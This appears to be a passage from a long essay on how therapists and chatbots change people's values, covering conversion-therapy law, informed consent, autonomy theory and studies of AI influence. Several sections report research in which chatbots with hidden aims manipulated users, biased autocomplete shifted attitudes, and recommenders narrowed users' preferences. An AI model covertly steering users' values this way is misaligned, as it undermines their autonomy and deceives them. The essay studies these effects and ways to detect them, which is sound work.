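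Jackson seems right that a therapist's competence can't be separated from what the therapist says, and Gorsuch seems right that a profession can be confidently wrong about which desires are healthy. Neither point settles whether Chiles's work is good for her clients, and the majority didn't try to settle that. The Court considered Colorado's ban only as applied to Chiles's talk therapy, left its application to physical methods alone, and sent the case back to the lower courts to apply a stricter test. The American Counseling Association's *Supreme Court Ruling in Chiles v. Salazar Poses Serious Threat* (2026) inaccurately describes the Court as having overturned the ban. ACES, an association for people who train counsellors, summarized the ruling more accurately, calling it narrow and noting that the Court had not addressed safety or efficacy.

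### What the evidence shows

The professional bodies agree that attempts to change orientation don't work. In a report that Jackson quotes, the APA found no empirical evidence that any therapy in childhood can change adult same-sex orientation. A federal agency found no peer-reviewed research showing that such efforts work for young people whose gender identity differs from their sex, or benefit them or their families. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Statement on the Supreme Court Decision in Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) says that conversion therapy is not a legitimate treatment.

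There is also considerable evidence of harm. The National Register of Health Service Psychologists' *Statement on Supreme Court Decision in Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) cites a systematic review by Forsythe and colleagues (2022), which found higher rates of psychological distress, depression, substance use and suicide attempts. Former clients in the APA's report described consequences including depression, guilt, self-hatred, suicidal thoughts and damaged family relationships, and many who had first reported benefits later reported harm.

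Much of this evidence comes from people's own reports, and it is hard to tell how much of the difference in rates is caused by the sessions themselves. Families who send a child to conversion therapy may also reject the child in other ways, which would cause distress even without the therapy. But there are good reasons to expect the sessions to do some harm. The therapist tells the client that part of him needs fixing and gives him a goal he will probably fail to reach, and some former clients describe that failure as a major cause of their distress. Since there is no good evidence of benefit, uncertainty about the size of the harm doesn't help the case for offering the treatment.

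### What the law allows and what the profession allows

The First Amendment limits governments, not professional associations, so the American Counseling Association (ACA) can still expel a member for practising conversion therapy. The grounds would be another standard of its 2014 code, which bars counsellors from using techniques when substantial evidence suggests harm, even if a client requests them. The Pennsylvania Counseling Association's *PCA Releases Statement Opposing Conversion Therapy* (2026) states that counsellors' ethical duties remain the same while the law on state regulation shifts. It also urges people to ask the ACA to reject conversion therapy by name in the new code.

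Enforcement is weak because an association can expel a counsellor, but she keeps her licence unless the state licensing board also acts. The board is part of the government, so a counsellor disciplined for what she said in a session could raise the same objection as Chiles, even if the board was applying the association's own code. A general ban on harmful techniques looks more neutral than Colorado's law and might fall into the category that Kagan left open, but Jackson doubted that such a category exists. Former clients can still sue for malpractice.

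The ban on harmful techniques also usefully limits the "client's goals" position. A counsellor who won't try to change a client's sexual orientation doesn't have to judge whether his wish to change is good or bad. She can say that the method doesn't work and may hurt him, as a doctor would about a useless operation. Because her refusal is based on evidence, it doesn't break the rule against turning clients away over personal values, and she can still help him with whatever made him want the change.

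This reasoning covers fewer cases than it might seem to. Suppose an adult client accepts that his attraction to men will not change, but his faith matters more to him than a relationship and he wants help staying celibate. The evidence that therapists can't change sexual orientation doesn't show that he is making a mistake. A counsellor who keeps raising the possibility of dating men may be imposing her values on him, even if she thinks of it as support.

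### When the wish to lose a desire comes from pressure

A gay teenage client who wants to stop being attracted to men has a second-order desire, just like a drinker who wants to stop wanting a drink. One difference is that drinking would damage the drinker's liver even if everyone around him approved, while the teenager's attraction may make him miserable mainly because his parents would be ashamed of him. If they came to accept it, he might have no reason left to want it gone.

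That can't be the whole test, since people often have good reasons to change that depend on how others react. A man who wants to lose his taste for cruel jokes because his wife can't stand them isn't a victim of pressure. What the person was told and what he could refuse without serious consequences seem more important. Jackson's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court describes Mathew Shurka, who went through conversion therapy as a child. A therapist told him that being gay was a curable mental illness and that he could never live a happy life unless he was cured. His therapists later decided that his mother was the cause and told him to avoid speaking with her, and for three years he barely did. Anyone who believed what Shurka was told would want to be cured, so a therapist can give a client a goal and then claim to be following the client's own.

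To judge whether a client's wish is his own, a therapist can ask whether it rests on a false factual claim, whether he would still have it if his family promised to love him either way, and whether he could tell the therapist he had changed his mind without losing his home. For minors, the answer to the last question is often no, because they depend on the people who brought them to therapy. The second question is harder to use because an adult's religious convictions may also come from his upbringing, and imagining him without that upbringing means imagining someone else. Philosophers have several competing theories of when a desire is a person's own.

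The accountant asked for help to stop disappointing her father, a wish that his harshness had produced. A therapist who simply served that wish would have helped her please him better, but setting it aside as the result of pressure would have required some view of what she wanted underneath. The therapist could easily have based that view on their own values. The cautious course is to raise with her the question of whether the wish is her own and let her answer it, and to do the same if she later says she no longer cares what he thinks.

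### A chatbot's leanings and the number of people it talks to

A chatbot has leanings even though it has no personal life, because its training makes some answers more likely than others. In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) gave the August 2023 versions of four models a 57-item values questionnaire ten times each and compared the answers with those of 53,472 people from 49 countries. All four models put more weight than people did on self-direction and universalism (tolerance and concern for everyone and for nature), and less on achievement, power and security. Each model also had its own value profile, which strongly predicted which side it took in mental health dilemmas that set one value against another.

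The researchers had to ask each model to rate the personality that its creators wanted it to have, so the scores may partly reflect how the models describe themselves. The scores are also a poor guide to how such models affect users. In the later experiment by Rahman and colleagues, conversations with newer chatbots briefly led people to give more weight to success and status, roughly the opposite of what these profiles would suggest. The two studies used different models, so their results don't contradict each other, but a developer who wants to know how a chatbot shifts people's values has to measure those values in the people who use it.

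The rule against imposing values depends on a therapist noticing her own disapproval and getting training or supervision. For a chatbot, the developer has to take on these duties. The related rule on referral also makes little sense for a chatbot, because every copy of the same model has the same leanings, and a user who opens a new conversation for a second opinion may get the same opinion in different words.

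This uniformity matters more than it might seem. Suppose that 10,000 therapists each lean toward or away from independence at random, with a standard deviation of one point around neutral. The average of their leanings will typically be only about 1/√10,000, or 0.01 points, from neutral, so their influence on the population nearly cancels out even if they influence many individual clients. If one model with a one-point leaning talks to all of those clients, nothing cancels. (Real therapists share a profession and often a social background, so their leanings cancel much less neatly than this.)

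A small push can also affect many people without being visible in any one conversation. Suppose a million users ask a chatbot about a difficult parent, and 10 per cent would have broken off contact anyway. If the chatbot's choice of questions raises this to 11 per cent, another 10,000 people stop speaking to a parent. Each transcript would still show a sympathetic chatbot asking reasonable questions. Someone applying the value-imposition rule can identify a chatbot that lectures its users or treats their disagreement as a problem, but can detect one-sided questioning only by comparing many conversations, including ones where users start with the opposite wish.

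The three fallback positions also apply to chatbots, with some changes. A developer can publish a model's known leanings, though few users will read about them. Restricting a chatbot to health values would have been disastrous in 1952. A single model trained on the professional consensus could have told every gay user in the country that he was ill, and those users would have had no dissenting therapist to turn to. Following each user's stated goals has a great advantage at this scale because it spreads the choice among many people. But a chatbot that always did so would help a frightened fifteen-year-old try to get rid of his attraction to boys. After months of conversation, it might also be following goals it had helped to produce.

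The best of these rules for a chatbot is probably to follow the user's goals by default but refuse methods that substantial evidence shows to be harmful. When refusing, the chatbot would explain that evidence and keep helping with the distress behind the request. Each exception needs a stated reason that outsiders can challenge, because a mistaken exception would affect all of the chatbot's users at once.

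## Informed consent to a change in one's values

A therapist who follows a client's goals may still change those goals, so the client also has to agree to the therapy itself. Informed consent is voluntary agreement by a competent person who understands the aims, methods, risks and alternatives, and it is renewed as the therapy goes on. Informed consent suits surgery well because patients usually want the same things after an operation as they did before it. It is harder to apply when the treatment may change the values the person will use to judge the result.

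### The elements of consent

Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, lists five elements of informed consent: competence, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and agreement. Any one of them can be missing when the others are present. A therapist might disclose everything in jargon that the client can't follow. Or the client might understand but agree only because her employer made therapy a condition of keeping her job.

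Nobody can disclose everything, so the usual test is whether a fact is material to the patient's decision. A risk of infertility is material, unlike the width of the needle in a blood test. A real chance that the accountant will stop wanting her father's approval is clearly material too.

The 2017 code of the American Psychological Association (APA) requires psychologists to explain the nature and expected course of therapy, the fees, any involvement of third parties and the limits of confidentiality. If the treatment is not established, they must also explain its risks and the alternatives. The draft code of the American Counseling Association has a longer list, which includes goals, techniques, risks, the role of technology and the consequences of refusing. Neither list includes the possibility that clients may come to want different things, though a careful therapist could raise it as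 a risk or as part of the expected course.

### How consent came to psychotherapy

According to *Informed Consent in Psychotherapy* (Beahrs and Gutheil, 2001), courts enforced the duty to obtain informed consent first for surgery, then for other medical procedures, and then for medication. For decades, they seldom enforced it for psychotherapy because sessions were private, the treatment was not physically invasive, and patients could rarely prove that the conversations had caused a particular harm.

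Lawsuits changed this in the late 1980s and the 1990s. In *Osheroff v. Chestnut Lodge*, a man spent a year in hospital receiving psychoanalytic treatment for depression, without relief. He said he recovered on antidepressants after he left, and complained that nobody had told him about that option. The case settled, so it set no precedent, but it started a long argument within psychiatry. Other suits involved clients who had come to believe during therapy that someone had abused them long ago. At first these clients sued the people they accused. Courts began to hold therapists liable for harm to the accused in 1994, with the Ramona case. Plaintiffs again often complained that the therapist had not mentioned alternatives or contrary evidence.

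Beahrs and Gutheil think consent also makes therapy work better. Patients who know their options do more of the work themselves, and are less likely to idolise and depend on a therapist who admits that other treatments exist. Consent also counteracts what they call parochialism, in which a school of therapy draws patients into its beliefs, ignores contrary evidence and disparages anyone who disagrees. A patient in such a school could adopt its values without hearing any objection to them.

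But too much disclosure can do harm. A long list of dangers may frighten off someone in crisis, or even suggest problems the client would not otherwise have had. Treating therapy like surgery also implies that the client is passive. Neither person knows at the outset where the conversations will lead. Beahrs and Gutheil therefore recommend that therapists disclose what matters to the individual client, admit what they don't know, and return to the subject as therapy continues.

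They have another reason for returning to it, which bears directly on value change. Patients have competing interests, some concealed, and a therapist can strengthen one of them just by paying more attention to it. When an insurer pays for therapy as medical treatment, Beahrs and Gutheil think the therapy's only legitimate aim is to relieve symptoms. Other aims may be acceptable, but the therapist should discuss them explicitly. By this standard, the accountant's therapist should have discussed the change with her when the work moved from her feeling sick after criticism to whether she wanted her father's approval at all.

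### Agreeing to want different things

In her talk *The Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. Your friends and relatives have already done it, and they all say it is wonderful. But you can't find out what being a vampire is like without becoming one, and by then you will care about different things. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if you can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes your core values or preferences. Her main real-life example is having a first child. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), she argues that it isn't rational to decide whether to have a child based on what you imagine having one would be like.

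The first feature is a fairly small problem for the accountant. She probably has friends who don't care what their fathers think, and there are surely people whose approval she herself doesn't need, so she can partly imagine the result.

The second feature is more serious. Suppose that before therapy she would rate a life devoted to pleasing her father at 8 out of 10 and a life without that wish at 3, and that therapy would reverse the two ratings. She will then be glad of her choice whether she accepts therapy or declines it. To choose the better life, she has to decide whether to use her current ratings or the ones she would have after therapy, and better information about what therapy does won't settle that.

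For the same reason, the vampires' enthusiasm is weak evidence that the transformation was good for them. If the transformation itself makes people approve of it, they would approve either way. Regret is more informative, because a person who regrets the change does so despite any such effect.

### The dispute over psychedelic therapy

Philosophers and psychiatrists have argued about this problem most directly over psychedelic drugs, such as psilocybin, which clinicians give alongside psychotherapy. A single session may change a person's values. In *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and Askari analysed a trial in which healthy volunteers took one dose of psilocybin or a placebo. They found no significant effect on personality, but feelings of bliss and unity during the session helped to explain later changes in values. In an early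 pooled analysis that Jacobs cites, 18 per cent of participants reported that their values had changed for the better, and 5 per cent for the worse.

*Ethics and ego dissolution* (Smith and Sisti, 2020) proposes "enhanced consent" for psilocybin treatment. The clinician tells patients that they may become more spiritual even if they aren't now, and that their families may see them as different, and asks whether any of these changes would be difficult for them. Without such a conversation, an atheist might assume that only believers have religious experiences on psilocybin. If the treatment works partly by making people suggestible, the warning could make it less effective. Smith and Sisti reply that some patients may not want a treatment that works that way, so patients need to know that it might.

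They also consider the objection that nobody can consent to what they can't imagine. They answer that people validly agree to marriages, jobs and ordinary psychotherapy without being able to imagine the results fully. Jacobs objects that a spouse does not have a doctor's professional duty of care toward a vulnerable patient. He separates two purposes of informed consent. One is to ensure the clinician has permission, which he thinks enhanced consent can achieve. The other is to help patients choose what fits their values, which he thinks is impossible when the treatment may change those values. His best example is a trial of psilocybin for smokers who averaged 18 cigarettes a day and seven attempts to quit. Afterwards, participants often described quitting as one of the least important effects of the study.

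Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, replies that patients don't need to imagine the outcome of therapy if they know that their current condition is unbearable. Someone with severe depression who could gain a lot and is unlikely to get worse can rationally accept a change that she can't picture. Villiger supports this with a pooled response rate of 57 per cent for psychedelic therapy and a rate of 0.9 per cent for negative symptoms after sessions at two research centres. He doubts that the argument covers most smokers, because he thinks their later indifference to quitting suggests that smoking had not made their lives very bad.

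That inference seems wrong. People who have tried to quit seven times and then volunteer for an experimental drug trial presumably care about quitting. They ranked the importance of quitting after taking the drug, which may have changed their values, so the ranking is poor evidence of what they wanted before. The 0.9 per cent figure counts symptoms, so it would not include a patient who feels well but has acquired values she would once have rejected.

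Villiger's argument also covers only what a person rejects in her present life. The accountant hated feeling sick after her father's criticism, but she didn't reject her wish for his approval. The argument could therefore justify her consent to relief from the sickness, but not to losing the wish. Jacobs's distinction fits her case better. She can permit conversations that may change her values, but she can't know beforehand that the result will be right for her.

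### Consenting in stages

Smith and Sisti, like Villiger, regard ordinary therapy as an easier case because it is slow. The client can look at what has happened so far and decide whether to continue. But a slightly different person gives each new consent, which weakens this safeguard. Suppose the accountant's wish for approval starts at 14 points and falls by one point a month. At the start she would have refused to lose all 14, but she would accept the loss of any single point, so she could agree every month until all 14 were gone.

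Jacobs quotes a similar worry from Saks and Golshan about psychoanalysis. They argue that clients can't understand transference until it happens, and by then are too caught up in it to consent or decline freely.

A therapist can reduce this problem by comparing the client's current values with those she held at the start of therapy, as well as with those she held last month. At the first session, the client could write down what she would consider a bad outcome, and they could reread the note every few months. She might disagree with it by then, but she would see how much her views had changed and could ask what had changed them.

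Another option is to consent to a method and keep the right to stop. The accountant can understand in advance what it means to test a belief by skipping a phone call, even if she can't foresee what she will want afterwards. The right to stop protects her well against changes she dislikes while they are happening, but not against a change that also removes her wish to stop. Stopping also won't necessarily bring back what she used to want.

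A stricter rule would require the accountant's approval both before and after the change. This would rule out changes that people approve of only after they have been converted, but it would also rule out hers, since at the start she would have called the outcome a failure. A more workable rule would require her to approve of the risk beforehand and the result afterward. The therapist could say early on, "Some people who do this work end up caring less about a parent's opinion. How would you feel if that happened to you?" If she is willing to take that chance and later approves of the result, her consent is probably about as good as consent to a change of values can be. If she says she would hate it, the therapist can still help with the sickness but should leave the wish alone unless she reopens the question.

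A therapist who never risked such a change would also be making a choice for the client. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) asks whether it is wrong to cause a transformative experience in someone else and whether it is wrong to try to prevent one. If the therapist never brings up the father, the accountant keeps a wish that his harshness produced, and nobody asked for her consent to that either.

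### What counts as consent with a chatbot

People who use a chatbot have usually accepted its terms of service, which is poor evidence of consent to a change in their values. Few people read the terms, and a document they accept when opening an account can't explain what might happen in a conversation about their father a year later. The company also usually knows little about their competence to consent. A user who clicks "accept" may be a child, drunk or in the middle of a manic episode.

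A request for information gives clearer but narrow permission. If the accountant asks how long it takes to retrain as a nurse, she has agreed to hear a true answer, including unwelcome facts such as a cut in pay. These facts may change what she wants, but she can check them and decide what they mean for her. Her question does not give the chatbot permission to spend the next month persuading her to leave accountancy.

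A person who asks for coaching toward a stated goal authorises directive influence, which aims at a particular outcome, but only toward that goal. Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I want to ring my father only on Sundays. Push me if I weaken." If she is tempted to ring him on a Tuesday, the chatbot may remind her of her reasons for waiting, but it may not work toward ending contact with him.

The right response is less clear if she writes on Tuesday that she wants to ring him after all. This could be the weakness she asked for help with, or she could have changed her mind. A good chatbot coach would have asked at the start how she wanted it to tell the difference. Without such an agreement, the chatbot should remind her once of what she said and then accept her answer.

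Most users say nothing about being influenced. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, warn against treating ordinary engagement with a chatbot as consent to persuasion. The young adults whom Teng and colleagues secretly steered had agreed to talk with a chatbot, but not to let it change their moral judgments. A chatbot can't ask permission for every influence, because even its choice of questions has some effect. A reasonable rule is that if a user hasn't mentioned influence, the chatbot may help with what she asked but should ask before deliberately trying to change one of her goals. Emergencies should be an exception, as they are in medicine, so a chatbot shouldn't need permission to urge a suicidal user to call for help.

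In an invented exchange, the accountant asks a chatbot to help her apologise to her father for missing last night's call. The chatbot writes the apology and adds, "I could also ask you about whether you want to keep calling every night, but that might change how you feel about the calls. Would you like to talk about it, or should I leave it?" She replies, "Leave it. He's ill this week." The chatbot answers, "Okay. I won't bring it up again unless you do. I hope he feels better soon."

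She gets the apology before the question, so she loses nothing by refusing. The chatbot names the subject and tells her that discussing it could change her feelings, which is material information in a form she can understand. But asking still influences her somewhat, because she may now wonder what is wrong with the calls. If the chatbot asked again every evening, its requests would become pressure. If she had said yes, she would have agreed to one discussion, in which the chatbot should also be willing to consider reasons for keeping the calls.

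### Do warnings protect people?

Consent depends on disclosure, but telling people about an influence may not help them resist it. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 2,582 participants, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (March 2026). Participants wrote about social issues, and Science News Explores' *Sneaky* gives as examples whether schools should use standardised tests and whether felons should be allowed to vote. Some wrote without AI help, while others saw autocomplete suggestions that the researchers had biased toward one side.

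The attitudes of people who used the assistant moved toward its position, and Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that this happened even when they ignored the suggestions. An earlier version of the work, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), reported that most participants were unaware of the bias. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* says that warning participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments for the same position. The researchers think this is because people who accept biased suggestions end up writing the biased view themselves, which can change what they believe. That can't be the whole explanation if people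 who ignored the suggestions also changed their attitudes.

Smith and colleagues had more success with an interface called DISARM, which exposes manipulation during the conversation. They analysed data from 488 US adults, who rated from 0 to 100 how true they thought various statements were. Each participant then asked a chatbot for advice on a related topic. Everyone's chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money toward high-risk decisions. Participants sent seven to ten messages and then rated the statement again.

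After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags showed them which replies used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. They could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 participants talked to the same chatbot without any of this.

Beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points toward the chatbot's aim without disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a 78 per cent reduction (d = 0.50). Participants who saw the disclosures also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.51 out of 7 compared with 5.02. Confidence in the belief rose by about 11 points in both groups. The disclosures reduced the shift even though participants confronted the chatbot about its motives in only 4.6 per cent of their messages.

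The 12-point difference is good evidence because Smith and colleagues assigned people to the two groups at random. The 78 per cent figure is less certain. The interface offered participants topics on which their first ratings were low, so regression to the mean may have raised their second ratings. If regression added 3 points in both groups, the chatbot's own effect would have been 12.3 points without disclosures and 0.3 with them, a reduction of about 98 per cent.

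The experiment also had no honest chatbot for comparison. People who see the word "manipulation" next to good advice might reject it too, so the result doesn't show that the labels help people tell good influence from bad. Smith and colleagues note that in earlier research, disclosure sometimes backfired in other ways, leading people to give biased advice too much weight or to feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

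The labels in DISARM may have worked where the general warning failed because they pointed to particular phrases and named the chatbot's aim during the conversation. But the two studies also differed in their tasks, topics and measures. To find out what made the difference, researchers would have to compare a general warning with specific labels on the same task.

Even if specific labels would solve the problem, they are hard to produce. DISARM could label the chatbot's tactics because Smith and colleagues had the chatbot plan its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface read the plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, with kappa values of 0.35 to 0.49 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). An AI classifier's agreement with them was close to chance, at 0.01 to 0.11.

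A company might be able to read its chatbot's plans, but preference training can produce a leaning that never appears in them. In that case, the company can honestly disclose only how users' values have tended to change after similar conversations, and it has to measure those changes first. A user who has read this disclosure still hasn't agreed to anything, so the chatbot also needs to let her refuse and keep getting help.

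## Autonomy: when a changed desire is still the person's own

A person can agree to a conversation, know its risks and still come away with a desire that somebody else put there. Therapists have a duty to respect their clients' autonomy, which is roughly the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own. This duty is hard to fulfill when the conversation changes those reasons and motives.

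### Leaving choices alone or protecting the chooser

In *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003), John Christman divides self-rule into independence from manipulation by others and the capacity to rule oneself. A therapist might therefore respect a client's autonomy by leaving her choices alone, or by protecting her ability to form and revise her values. The same conduct usually does both, but not always.

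A hypothetical client, Dana, has a partner who keeps her bank card, reads her messages and shouts at her when she has seen friends. She now hardly sees them. She tells her therapist that she loves him, that she is staying, and that she wants to learn how to stop provoking him. A therapist who aimed only to avoid interfering with her choices would teach her to keep calm and word things carefully. She might get good at this, but each month she would have less money, fewer friends and less practice at making decisions.

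A therapist who wanted to protect Dana's ability to choose would ask what happened the last time she disagreed with her partner, and whether she would call it "provoking" if a friend described the same row. These questions challenge a choice that Dana wanted left alone, and may make her less content with her partner. But she can refuse to answer them, and the decision to stay remains hers. If the therapist secretly arranged for Dana's sister to move her out, the therapist would take over the partner's role of deciding for her. Christman describes paternalism as interfering with someone's actions or knowledge, against her will and for her own good. He allows that this may sometimes be justified even when the person can still reflect and choose, but thinks it always involves some loss of respect for her.

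An AI system can also fail to protect this ability without interfering. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, warns that a system which satisfies people's current preferences too well may remove the friction that makes them reconsider. For example, a chatbot could write Dana a soothing message to her partner every night for years. But a chatbot allowed to disturb people's choices whenever it thought their autonomy needed protecting could justify almost any interference. It would need some way to tell which desires are a person's own.

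### Approving of the desire

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that free will depends on a person's second-order desires, which are desires about her own desires. His example is an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. If he takes the drug anyway, he can say that "a force other than his own" moved him, as quoted in Pomona College course notes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, other philosophers adopted Frankfurt's account as a model of autonomy. On this model, a desire is a person's own if she wholeheartedly wants it to move her to act.

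This explains why treating an addiction can increase a person's autonomy even though it weakens one of their strongest desires. It also implies that the accountant's changed desire is still her own, since she is glad of the change.

But the approval may itself be implanted. Suppose a chatbot spent fourteen months telling the accountant that she was finally becoming a woman who puts herself first. She could lose her wish for her father's approval and also come to admire people who have no such wish. Her approval of the change would then prove as little as the enthusiasm of Paul's vampires. Requiring her to approve of that approval raises the same problem, because the chatbot could have implanted the second approval too.

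Requiring people to identify with their desires is also too strict in some cases. A man may be ashamed of how badly he wants to win at chess, but the desire is still his. Partly because of such objections, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin dropped this requirement and required only that people be able to ask whether they identify with their desires.

Knobe (2024) raises a different doubt in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*. When Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, many people feel that the wish reflects her true self. But if she wants a sober life and wishes she craved heroin, the wish seems much less like the real Sandra. People may be picking whichever desire they think is better for her and calling it her own. A therapist who did this would be imposing values while believing that they came from the client.

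### Accepting how the desire arose

Christman's answer to the problem of implanted approval is to look at the desire's history. His *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) starts from the fact that nobody is self-made, so a desire can't fail to be one's own just because other people helped to cause it. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions, which amount to the following:

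1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Her lack of resistance did not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman first wrote about desires, but in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993) he said he hoped the model would also apply to values and character traits.

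The conditions work well for the case of the flattering chatbot. If the accountant learned that it had praised every step she took to distance herself from her father and changed the subject whenever she remembered something kind about him, she might well object. The conditions also distinguish objecting to a process from disliking its result. If she could have watched a recording of her whole therapy before it began, she might have disliked the ending without objecting to anything her therapist did.

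The weakness is that her acceptance may be naive. Suppose she reads every message from the chatbot and isn't troubled, because she thinks it was only being kind. She may be rational and not deceiving herself, but she doesn't know how preference training may have shaped its replies, and she couldn't learn this from the messages. Similarly, if Dana grew up believing that women should defer to their partners, she might accept how she came to defer to hers.

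Mele points out that Christman's third condition has another gap because it covers only reflection on how the desire developed. Dana may have had good reasons at 22 to trust her partner with money but now be unable to consider that he might be misusing it. Christman told Mele that he also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present.

People can also fail to resist an influence without accepting it. In an experiment reported in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI that tailored its advice to each participant's context changed people's decisions. Participants reported feeling more influenced, but their opinion of the AI didn't measurably change. They may have thought the influence was fine, or they may not have cared enough to rate the AI lower. A company therefore can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its users accept how their desires are changing.

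### Being able to change course

Nora Ammann, who works on AI safety, argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann counts a change as illegitimate if the person can't direct and correct the process, or if something significantly impedes her ability to do so. This test can be applied while the change is happening, without reconstructing its history or guessing what the person would have accepted. An observer could check whether Dana can slow the conversation down, hear the other side or drop the subject, and whether the chatbot lets her.

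As an example of a failure, Ammann describes an AI assistant that gets better at predicting what its user wants to eat by narrowing the user's tastes to burgers and fries. Nobody forces the user to order them, but someone who no longer comes across other dishes has little reason to change what they order.

This example also shows why being able to stop is not enough for autonomy. The accountant could close the chatbot's window on any evening, but if the conversations have gradually made her lose interest in everyone who might have argued with the chatbot, little would prompt her to. For the ability to stop to be worth protecting, it would have to include some contact with the alternatives.

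The test can also be too strict. Imagine a man with a drinking problem who checks himself into a clinic on the condition that the staff keep him there for a week, even if he asks to leave. He can't correct course that week, but the resulting change seems to be as much his own as any. One way to handle this case is to consider his preferences about how his preferences form, which *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls preference-change preferences. He chose the process knowing he would want to escape it. But that choice makes the clinic acceptable only if it was his own, and an influence can also shape preferences about processes.

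### Autonomy and other people

All three tests focus on what the individual thinks or can do. On relational accounts, autonomy also depends on social conditions. Baumann (2008) distinguishes causally relational accounts, on which other people help produce and maintain a person's autonomy, from constitutively relational ones, on which certain social relationships are part of what autonomy is.

On a causal account, Dana's isolation matters because it weakens her ability to think about her situation. She has nobody to talk to about it and no money to try anything different. On a constitutive account, she may lack autonomy while her partner controls her life, even if she reflects clearly and wants to stay. This account has some appeal, because she would still be without her bank card however clearly she reflected.

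However, a constitutive account can lead a theorist to judge someone non-autonomous because the theorist disapproves of her way of life. A nun may take a vow of obedience after years of careful thought. If living under another person's authority is enough to make her non-autonomous, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns, only ways of life that the theorist finds acceptable will count as autonomous. A therapist who held a constitutive account could dismiss anything Dana said in favour of staying.

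The causal account avoids this problem and still has practical consequences. *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Christman, 2025) mentions the philosopher Joel Anderson's idea that autonomy needs social "scaffolding", which includes technology. A chatbot could be part of Dana's scaffolding by letting her think aloud at two in the morning. It could also weaken her other support if she used it instead of ringing the one friend who would notice a bruise. The transcript might not show that loss, so someone assessing the chatbot would also need to know what had happened to her other relationships.

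### The preferences she would have had

Some AI researchers have proposed a more measurable standard, judging an AI's influence by the user's counterfactual preferences, those the user would have had without it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed this idea for the programs that choose which videos or articles to show people. Such a program can look successful because it has made users' tastes easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues therefore scored users' choices by the preferences those users would otherwise have developed.

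Suppose that Tom, a father of two, gives family a weight of 0.7 and career a weight of 0.3. After months of talking to a chatbot, his weights are 0.4 and 0.6. He then gets a job offer in another city, which scores 2 for family and 8 for career. An option's value is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight, so with his original weights the new job is worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8.

| Option | Family score | Career score | Value with original weights | Value with shifted weights |
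| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New job | 2 | 8 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Staying | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

Tom takes the job and is satisfied, because it is the better choice given how much weight he now gives each consideration. If those weights would not have changed without the chatbot, its influence led him to take a job he would otherwise have rejected in favour of staying.

The verdict depends on that assumption. The two options are equally good when the weight on family is 5/11, or about 0.45. If Tom's children were about to leave home and his weight on family would have fallen to 0.4 even without the chatbot, the job would have been the better choice.

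The measure that Carroll and colleagues used subtracts the value of a person's choices under the counterfactual preferences from their value under the actual ones. For Tom's new job, this is 5.6 − 3.8 = 1.8, which would be a warning sign. But if he had turned the job down after the same shift in his weights, the result would be 5.0 − 6.5 = −1.5, which would not be a warning sign. The measure can therefore miss a large change in someone's priorities until an option arises that reveals it.

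Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would have compared users with people who could take in all the available content. Since nobody can, they used random recommendations as a stand-in for having no recommender. They tested the method on simulated users whose tastes could drift toward areas where their choices were easier to predict. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 by the users' changed preferences and −1.09 by their counterfactual ones. When the training also rewarded staying close to the users' initial and counterfactual preferences, the scores were 5.28 and 4.57. Engagement was thus about 30 per cent lower, but the recommender led to choices that the users would have valued without its influence. However, the researchers had deliberately built a setting in which manipulation was rewarded, and real people's preferences change in more complicated ways.

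### Nobody can observe the counterfactual

No one can observe what Tom would have wanted without the chatbot, so someone has to estimate it, and the estimate can be badly wrong. In the simulation, Carroll and colleagues also had a model predict the users' preferences from their past choices. It estimated the engagement-trained recommender's score by counterfactual preferences at +2.05, when the true score was −1.09. The model still ranked this recommender below the one with the penalty, so its estimates were useful for comparing the two. With real users, though, there would be no true score to check the estimates against.

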